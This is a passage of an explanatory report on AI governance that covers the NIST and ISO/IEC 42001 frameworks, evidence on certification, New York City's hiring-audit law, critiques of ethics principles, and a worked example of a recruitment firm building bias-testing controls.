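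Simons and Broniatowski had the language model GPT-5.5 play four roles at a lender, from senior executive to system owner, and apply NIST's framework to difficult cases. A language model also scored the 120 answers. The simulated staff had little trouble turning the framework into tasks for their own role. They more often failed to connect those tasks with someone with the authority to act. The framework also suited a conventional credit model better than an AI assistant for underwriters, because much of the assistant's risk depended on how people relied on it. The researchers did not set out to predict how real employees behave, so these results are best treated as hypotheses. They do suggest asking of any governance report who can change something after reading it.

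### What older ISO standards did

No study yet seems to have compared companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 with similar uncertified ones. Researchers have made such comparisons for ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO 14001 (environmental management), which have much the same structure as ISO/IEC 42001.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of certification is self-selection. Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and the better-run ones may be more likely to do so. Suppose 100 careful banks wrongly refuse 1% of applicants and 100 careless banks wrongly refuse 3%. Sixty of the careful banks and ten of the careless ones obtain a certificate, but none of them changes anything as a result. The certified banks would then have an average error rate of 1.3%, compared with 2.4% for the others. A customer could reasonably use the certificate to pick a bank, but a regulator who required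 every bank to get one would not reduce the error rates.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) tried to reduce this problem by matching Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The standard may have helped the companies more than it protected their workers, though workplace safety is not its main purpose. Matching cannot account for differences that researchers cannot measure, such as the ambition of a company's managers.

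The results for ISO 14001 are mixed. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, after allowing for their earlier records and for self-selection. Barla (2007) found that certification did not reduce the solids in the waste water of Quebec paper mills or the volume they discharged.

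Differences in how seriously companies apply the standard could explain part of this. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, examined nine certified organisations and found that the system was often ceremonial, with documents and audits that had little connection to daily work. Researchers call this "decoupling". A bank would be decoupling if its loan officers approved whatever the model proposed and filled in the required reasons just before the auditor's visit.

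Self-selection and decoupling almost certainly apply to ISO/IEC 42001 as well, since companies choose whether to take part and auditors see only a sample of the records. However, the size of any benefit from earlier standards can't be assumed to be the same for ISO/IEC 42001. American factories report many of their emissions to the government, so researchers could check whether certified plants polluted less, but no comparable register covers wrongful loan refusals or unfair rejections by hiring tools. Customers of companies certified under ISO 9001 also notice a faulty product and complain, whereas a rejected applicant rarely learns that a model made a mistake. AI models also change more often than most factories, so an improvement found at one audit may not last until the next.

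### New York City's law on hiring tools

Companies may not disclose information even when a law requires it. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no limit on differences in these rates, so it allows employers to keep using a tool even if the differences are large, though other discrimination laws still apply.

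In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students found reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights that output above any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of two companies using the same software, only one might need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this test. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, believe that its tool is exempt, have sent notices by email, or be ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can confirm that an employer complies but not that it doesn't.

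The same discretion affects the published results. In the reports that Wright's team collected, 96% of the ratios between groups were above 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. This figure may not be representative, because employers with worse results had good reason not to publish them. A discrimination case can cost far more than the fines, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

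In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one. The reports often lacked data on applicants' sex or race, and Gerchick and colleagues found that the missing data could often turn a pass into a fail. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 410 of 1,000 women, a passing ratio of 0.82. It also selects 40 of 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 200 were women, the ratio would drop to 0.75 and the tool would fail. Some employers or auditors also replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to tell whether a tool has improved.

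Even a complete audit may miss discrimination. A Stanford study found that hiring tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department. The lost calls were a serious fault because enforcement relied on complaints, and rejected candidates seldom know that a tool assessed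 them.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) explains that it has since gained more money and staff and a commissioner known for tough enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools and other systems, but the department's new powers and proposed rules mostly concern consumers. Nobody can yet say whether the law has reduced discrimination, though it has created a market for auditors and produced some public data. A similar law would work better if it required every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses such a tool, because failing to answer would then be a violation that the city could detect.

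### Mittelstadt's argument and the charge of ethics washing

If even a law can have so little visible effect, a voluntary statement of principles might seem useless. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt developed the best-known version of this argument. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles or values for AI, as Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reports, and many resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. He argues that principles work in medicine because of institutions and habits that AI development lacks:

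- **Common aims and duties.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a formal duty to act in the patient's interest. The developers of a credit model have no such duty to applicants, and their employer answers to its shareholders.
- **Professional history.** Medicine refined its norms over centuries, often after terrible abuses. AI developers come from many fields and may never meet the people their systems harm.
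- **Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees, licences and precedents that turn a principle into a decision. Developers mostly have to interpret it themselves.
- **Accountability.** A doctor who violates professional standards can lose the right to practise, whereas AI developers need no licence.

Agreement on principles can also hide disagreement about what they mean. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found that guidelines around the world were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on how to interpret and implement them. For example, a bank might think it fair to apply the same cut-off score to everyone, while a group representing immigrants might insist that reliable borrowers from abroad be refused no more often than other reliable borrowers. Both could sign a statement in favour of fairness, and their disagreement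 would appear only when the bank set the score.

The charge of "ethics washing", which Metzinger made against the EU guidelines, is about motives. Mittelstadt finds the suspicion that companies publish principles to delay regulation "difficult to dismiss", because public commitments give lawmakers a reason not to act. He adds that concern for its reputation restrains a company only while the public is paying attention. This fits well with Google's removal of its exclusions on weapons and surveillance nearly seven years after the protests that led to them.

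Some papers defend principles while acknowledging their limits. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that principles are vague and provide little accountability, but proposes that internal auditors check systems against them before launch. For example, if a bank has promised to avoid unfair bias, its auditors have a reason to ask for error rates by group. This works only if the auditors can delay a launch. *From What to How* (2019) also acknowledges a large gap between principles and practice, but argues that people with different backgrounds would find it harder to design AI together without a common framework.

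Mittelstadt gave the best answer in his own paper when he wrote that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards the people AI affects. The EU AI Act partly meets this condition because it made much of the 2019 guidelines binding. It also weakens the claim that principles merely prevent regulation, although nobody knows whether the EU would have acted sooner without them. But the Act creates no general duty to act in a loan applicant's interest, and its main requirements for credit models do not apply until December 2027. Until then, Mittelstadt's objection describes the position of most applicants fairly well.

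## Choosing a framework and adapting it to an organisation

A framework is useful only if the organisation turns its general provisions into tasks for named people. It makes sense to settle first which laws apply, then choose one main framework, fill its gaps from the others, and rewrite the result as a single list of controls. The main framework supplies the structure and vocabulary of the organisation's rules. With two main frameworks, staff would have to learn two vocabularies and go through two sets of reviews for the same work.

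Suppose a recruitment software firm has 400 employees and sells in the EU and the United States. It buys a language model, trains it further on past job applications and sells the result as a tool that ranks applicants.

### Settling which laws apply

| Law | Why it matters to the firm | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The firm is the provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 (main duties) |
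| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | The firm must document the tool for its customers | 1 January 2027 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Many customers must tell applicants about the tool | 1 January 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Some customers need a yearly bias audit | July 2023 |
| Anti-discrimination and data protection laws | They cover hiring with or without AI | Already in force |

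The firm retrains its model twice a year, so it would be unwise to count on the AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market.

Colorado and California treat the same tool differently, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. Colorado's law covers a tool that makes, guides or assists a decision, unless the tool's influence is trivial, and it does not exempt small companies. California's rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They apply to companies that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

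In California, a tool does not replace human decision-making if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and a recruiter opens only the 50 that the tool ranked highest. The recruiter may well pass this test for those 50 applicants, but the tool probably made the decision for the other 950.

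Employers covered by California's rules must generally let applicants either opt out of the tool or appeal to a human reviewer. An exception covers tools that only assess people's ability to do the job and do so without unlawful discrimination. Employers who rely on this exception will need evidence that the tool qualifies, and will presumably ask the vendor for it. The firm's fairness tests therefore have a commercial use even where no law requires the firm itself to run them.

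### Choosing the backbone

A company's role in AI narrows the choice of framework considerably. A company that develops AI needs rules on design, testing and documentation, while one that only uses AI mostly needs rules on buying and supervising it. Recent tenders and customer questionnaires are the best guide to what customers want. ISO/IEC 42001 costs much less to introduce if the company already has another ISO management system. Size also matters, because the company needs enough staff to maintain the rules. If nobody outside the company needs proof, staying organised does not by itself justify the cost of a certificate.

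| Framework | Good choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | For vendors whose customers want independent proof | If the company is too small to run internal audits, or customers want proof that a model is accurate |
| EN 18286 | For providers of high-risk systems in the EU | If the company only uses AI or sells nothing in the EU |
| NIST AI RMF | For organisations that want detailed guidance without an audit | If customers insist on a certificate, or nobody has time to shorten the list |
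| OECD due diligence guidance | For companies whose main risks lie with suppliers or customers | If the company needs test methods or a list of specific harms |
| OECD AI Principles | For a short statement by the board | If staff need instructions |
| EU ethics guidelines and ALTAI | For a team that assesses a single system | If the company needs to prove that it complies with the AI Act |
| Own principles, like Google's | For a few firm bans | As the only rules, because managers can rewrite them |
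| Model card | For describing each model | For governing how people use a model |

The recruitment firm chooses ISO/IEC 42001 because it already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security, and customers asked for independent proof of AI governance in 12 of its last 20 tenders. If it sold only in the EU and customers did not ask for an ISO certificate, EN 18286 would be a reasonable choice instead.

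The firm then lists what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open and the source it will use to fill each gap. EN 18286 covers the quality management duties in Article 17 of the AI Act. NIST's Playbook provides methods for testing fairness, and the OECD guidance explains how to offer a remedy to applicants the tool has harmed. The firm uses model cards to describe its models. Because it has identified each gap, the firm does not need to adopt the rest of NIST's 72 subcategories.

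### From the framework to a list of controls

Adaptation starts with an inventory. The firm's IT department lists 14 uses of AI, and a staff survey and a review of expense claims turn up 12 more, mostly writing assistants and meeting transcribers. Employees often don't think of their tools as AI, so the survey asks which software helps people make decisions or write to customers. The ranking tool gets two entries because the firm sells it and its personnel department uses it to hire staff, which makes the firm both a provider and a deployer.

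The firm next sorts its systems into risk tiers. The OECD suggests screening every new system with a short questionnaire and examining it in depth only if the answers indicate a high risk. The firm asks five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output affects who gets a job and whether the system can act without a person's approval. It puts both entries for the ranking tool in the top tier, seven other systems in the middle tier and 17 in the bottom tier. A bottom-tier system, such as a spelling checker, needs only an owner and a line in the inventory.

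In the gap analysis, the firm compares its current practice with the laws and the backbone. It marks each provision as done with evidence, done without evidence, missing, or not applicable. "Done without evidence" is common. For example, the developers have always tested new releases for bias, but they keep the results in their own notes.

The firm then writes one list of controls for the whole company. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 alone has 38 controls, and the AI Act adds many duties, but one internal control can often satisfy several provisions, so the firm ends up with 41. For each control, the list records an owner, the evidence the control should produce, and its sources with their version or date. A crosswalk can suggest which provisions belong together, though somebody should read both texts before entering a match. The auditor will want a Statement of Applicability, and the firm can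 prepare most of it by filtering the list for ISO controls.

The firm will sometimes have to make exceptions to its own rules. For example, the supplier might release an urgent security fix for the language model before the documentation is ready. The head of compliance can then approve an exception that states the reason, any extra precautions and an expiry date 30 days away. If the documentation still hasn't arrived by then, a more senior manager has to decide whether to extend the exception. Without an expiry date, the exception would probably become permanent because nobody would have a reason to review it.

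Finally, the firm writes a model card for each system in the top two tiers. It cannot simply pass on the supplier's card, which describes the model before the firm retrained it on job applications.

### Three controls and one omission

The table shows how the firm rewrites three general provisions as controls for the ranking tool.

| | C-12: Selection rates | C-17: Human review | C-23: New model versions |
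|---|---|---|---|
| Original provision, in short | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results (NIST Measure 2.11) | Design the system so that people can oversee it (AI Act, Article 14) | Make sure suppliers support the organisation's approach to responsible AI (ISO/IEC 42001, A.10.3) |
| The firm's version | Before each release, compare how often each group reaches the top 5% and the top 20% of the ranking. A ratio below 0.80 at either point blocks the release | The software never rejects anyone by itself. It records whether a recruiter opened an application before rejecting it, and each customer receives the totals every month | Nobody installs a new version of the bought model until the supplier has described the changes and the firm has repeated C-12 |
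| Other sources | AI Act, Article 10 | NIST Map 3.5; California's rules | NIST Govern 6.1 |
| Owner | Head of compliance | Head of product | Head of engineering |
| Evidence | Signed test record | Software log and monthly reports | Supplier's notes, test record and approval |

C-17 takes this form because the firm cannot make its customers' recruiters read applications and can only give the employer a reliable record of whether they did. If a monthly report shows that recruiters rejected 700 of 1,000 applicants without opening their applications, the employer knows that California's rules probably cover those decisions. A recruiter can open an application without reviewing it carefully, so the control detects the worst cases and misses some of the others.

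One of the risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile concerns people who trust a system too much or become emotionally attached to it. The firm keeps the part about excessive trust, because recruiters may accept the ranking without thinking, but omits the part about attachment, because applicants never converse with the tool. It also records in the entry that it will reconsider the omission if it adds a chatbot that interviews applicants.

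### A numerical limit on selection rates

The tool only ranks applicants, so the firm has to decide what counts as selection. C-12 uses two cut-off points because some of the firm's customers interview one applicant in five and others one in twenty. Before a release, the firm runs the new version on 5,000 past applications, 2,000 from women and 3,000 from men.

| Part of the ranking | Women | Men | Women's rate | Men's rate | Ratio |
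|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% (1,000 applicants) | 370 | 630 | 18.5% | 21.0% | 0.88 |
| Top 5% (250 applicants) | 75 | 175 | 3.75% | 5.83% | 0.64 |

The release passes at the first cut-off and fails badly at the second. The top 250 includes 75 women and would need at least 87 to reach a ratio of 0.80. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand tests. If the firm had tested only the top 20%, it would have released a version that put women at a clear disadvantage with its most selective customers.

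The developers find that the model favours applicants without career breaks. They remove information about breaks for all applicants and repeat the test. The top 20% now includes 388 women and the top 5% includes 92, which gives ratios of 0.95 and 0.87. The developers also check that the new version is still good at identifying applicants whom recruiters judged qualified. Changing the input for everyone carries less legal risk than giving women a lower passing score, although the firm should still ask its lawyers.

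The limit of 0.80 comes from the four-fifths rule in the US federal guidelines on employee selection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, has proposed to rescind these guidelines. According to the law firm Ogletree, the government's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but the EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The Justice Department has concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution because they pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination.

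The firm keeps its limit anyway. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026) points out that employers will still be liable for disparate impact even if the EEOC rescinds the guidelines. Experts consulted for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) also advise employers to keep testing for unequal outcomes. Advisers who earn money from such tests have a reason to recommend them, but the firm has its own reasons. It sells in the EU, where Article 10 of the AI Act will require it to examine its data for bias, and its Californian customers want evidence that the tool does not discriminate. If the EEOC does rescind the guidelines, the firm will change the limit's listed source to "internal decision" and record who approved it.

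### A version for fifteen people

Suppose a 15-person architecture office uses a chatbot, a meeting transcriber and an image generator. It develops no AI and no customer has asked it for a certificate, so ISO/IEC 42001 would be a waste of money. NIST's framework is probably the best source, because the office can take just a few ideas from it, such as an inventory of its AI tools and named responsibilities, and fit them on one page.

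| Rule | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the tools on the office's list | Office manager | The list, with the date of the last change |
| Put no confidential client documents into a tool unless its terms rule out training on them | Project leader | A note in the project file |
| Check every dimension, cost and legal requirement that an AI tool suggests | The architect who signs the document | The architect's initials |
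| Do not use AI to rank or reject job applicants | Managing partner | The hiring file |
| Report AI mistakes at the Monday meeting | Everyone | The minutes |

The fourth rule saves the office a good deal of legal work. In the EU, an employer that ranks applicants with AI will have a deployer's duties for high-risk systems. The office would also have duties in Colorado despite its size, but it would probably fall below California's thresholds. Even without such a tool, an EU office has to support AI literacy among its staff and disclose any deepfakes, so it should add a short annual training session.

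The office manager reviews the page every six months and whenever somebody wants a new tool. If the partners decide to use AI in hiring after all, they will need more than one page.

### What San José, Workday and TELUS changed

San José, California, a city of almost a million people, already reviewed its AI purchases when NIST published its framework in 2023. The city kept its own process and used NIST's list of 72 subcategories as a "sanity check". Staff graded the city on each subcategory, from 1 for no action yet to 4 for an established practice that keeps improving. The average grades were 2.8 for the Map function, 2.3 for both Govern and Manage, and 1.7 for Measure.

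The low score for Measure partly reflects the scoring method. Many of Measure's subcategories concern developing models, and San José buys most of its AI. If eight of the 22 subcategories did not apply and each got a 1, the other 14 would have averaged about 2.1. An organisation that copies this exercise should mark such subcategories as not applicable and leave them out of the average.

San José still found that it lacked a citywide AI policy, regular staff education, a formal way for users to give feedback, and thorough procedures for evaluating systems in use. It planned steps to close all four gaps. Digital Government Hub's *San Jose AI Governance Handbook* (2025) describes the handbook the city later published, which has templates for assigning roles, reviewing AI systems and managing purchases.

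The city also told NIST that the exercise was "overly tedious and time-consuming". Staff gave some subcategories almost the same grades and comments because the differences were too subtle to matter, and found others vague or unattainable. San José wanted a shorter list for everyday work. Its experience is a good argument for using the full framework once to look for gaps, then a much shorter internal list.

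Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, started from the controls it already had. According to Workday's *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*, its privacy and data engineering team matched these controls with NIST's categories and subcategories and identified areas to refine. A group from several departments then wrote new guidelines and changed how the company rates the risk of a product. Workday also wrote a questionnaire for AI tools it buys, and gave developers and governance staff separate reporting lines.

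New parts of the programme and difficult cases go to an advisory board, which includes the chief legal, technology and compliance officers. The board has the authority to settle disputes, but its members are senior managers, and some are responsible for the products. The separate reporting lines are probably the more valuable change, because they give a developer's manager less power over the person who checks the work.

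The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS has combined its responsible AI, privacy and security reviews into one process. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), every AI project needs a "Data Enablement Plan" that covers all three areas. A central office of over 50 specialists supports this process. More than 500 employees in the business units have also trained as "data stewards" to help, which spreads the work to people who know how their teams use data.

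TELUS also added a rule that goes well beyond general fairness principles and that designers can apply without weighing anything up. After Indigenous people raised concerns about stereotypes and the effects on artists, the company publicly promised in June 2024 not to depict Indigenous people in AI-generated pictures or artworks. The same report also shows why references need checking before they are copied. It lists "ISO-41001" among the standards TELUS follows, but that number belongs to a facility management standard, and the company almost certainly means ISO/IEC 42001.

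TELUS wrote its report for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative in which organisations publish answers to a standard set of questions. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants in the first round found that writing a report clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. In May 2026 the OECD simplified the process for small firms and opened it to more companies that deploy AI (OECD, 2026). By then, more than 50 companies had pledged to take part.

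All three accounts come from the organisations themselves. NIST's *Use Cases* explains that NIST does not validate or endorse the examples it publishes. The OECD does not verify the Hiroshima reports either. San José's account is the most credible of the three because the city gave itself low grades and criticised the framework. None of the organisations reported whether its changes had reduced the number of wrong or unfair decisions.

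### Adapting and diluting

Some adaptations remove the part of the original text that protected people. The recruitment firm can test a proposed change by applying the new wording to past cases. If a manager wanted C-12 to say that the firm will "take differences in selection rates into account", the change would dilute the control, because the new wording would have allowed the release with a ratio of 0.64. If customers now interview fewer people, moving the lower cut-off from the top 5% to the top 3% adapts the control to how they use the tool.

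| Part of the rules | May the firm change it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, forms and order of work | Yes | The control's owner |
| Provisions of a voluntary framework | Yes, with a written reason | Head of compliance |
| Internal limits, such as the 0.80 ratio | Yes, but a looser limit needs a published reason | A board committee without sales staff |
| Annex A controls of ISO/IEC 42001 | It may omit a control if it can justify this to the auditor | Head of compliance |
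| Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 | Not if it wants to keep its certificate | Nobody |
| Promises to customers | Only if the customer agrees | Both parties |
| Legal duties | No | Nobody |

The law may impose a duty and leave the details to the company. For example, the AI Act will require the firm to examine its data for bias, but the firm may still choose between a ratio of 0.80 and one of 0.85.

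Loosening a rule is sometimes right. In April 2025, San José moved coding from the prohibited uses of generative AI to the high-risk ones. The city's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) records the move in a list of changes, so employees can see what changed and anyone who disagrees can object to it specifically. Google, by contrast, did not mention that it had removed its ban on weapons when it announced new principles that year.

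The City of San José's AI policy also separates the people who write AI policies from those who approve them. The digital privacy officer sets the policies, the city attorney's office reviews them from a legal perspective, and the chief information officer approves them. Some then go to the city council for a final decision. The person who gains from a looser rule should not be the one who approves it, so a company could copy this arrangement with a policy author, a lawyer, an executive and, for the most important limits, the board.

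A company that has left out much of a framework should also be careful how it describes its use of the framework. The recruitment firm can truthfully tell customers that it uses NIST's method for testing fairness. If it claimed to "follow the NIST AI RMF", a customer might assume it had addressed all 72 subcategories.

### Keeping the rules in use

Each version of the firm's control list has a number, a date, an owner and a next review date. A yearly review is enough for the general policy, but technical limits and lists of approved tools go out of date faster. TELUS likewise reviews its policies every year and updates its guidelines as practice develops.

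Sources also need dates. According to Workday's *Responsible AI Practices*, the company checks its programme against "Colorado's AI Act". This could mean the act of 2024, which never took effect, or the law that replaced it in 2026.

Some events call for a review before the next scheduled one. The OECD mentions entering a new country, developing a new system, restructuring, taking on new business partners and significant changes in the law. The recruitment firm uses four triggers for an early review.

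| Trigger | Example | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| New law or guidance | Colorado issues its final rules | Its lawyers compare them with the list within 30 days |
| New model | The supplier replaces the language model | It applies C-23 and updates the model card |
| Incident | A customer notices that the tool underrates foreign degrees | It corrects the fault, helps the applicants affected and finds out which control should have caught the problem |
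| Unused control | Nobody has filled in a form for 12 months | The owner repairs the control, merges it with another or deletes it |

Colorado's rules on automated decisions show why the first trigger is necessary. They were still in draft in October 2026, and Crenshaw expected the final version only shortly before 1 January 2027. He asked for at least twelve months between publication and the first duties. A firm that reviewed its controls only in June each year would be working from outdated rules for up to half a year.

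The firm also has to find out whether its controls catch problems. Recording who discovered each problem is more useful for this than counting completed forms or trained employees, which measures activity. Suppose the firm confirms 20 problems with the ranking tool in one year. Its controls caught 11 before release, and customers or applicants reported the other nine. The next year it confirms 30 problems, and its controls caught 24. The total rose, but the share caught by the controls also rose, from 55% to 80%, and the number that reached the public fell from nine to six.

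This measure covers only the problems that somebody noticed. A control that has never blocked a release is also hard to judge, because the releases may all have been good or the test may be unable to detect the faults. To find out, the firm can plant faults in ten versions of the model, including one that marks down applicants with career breaks, and give them to the testers along with some unaltered versions. If the testers catch seven, the firm can examine the other three to work out which tests to add.
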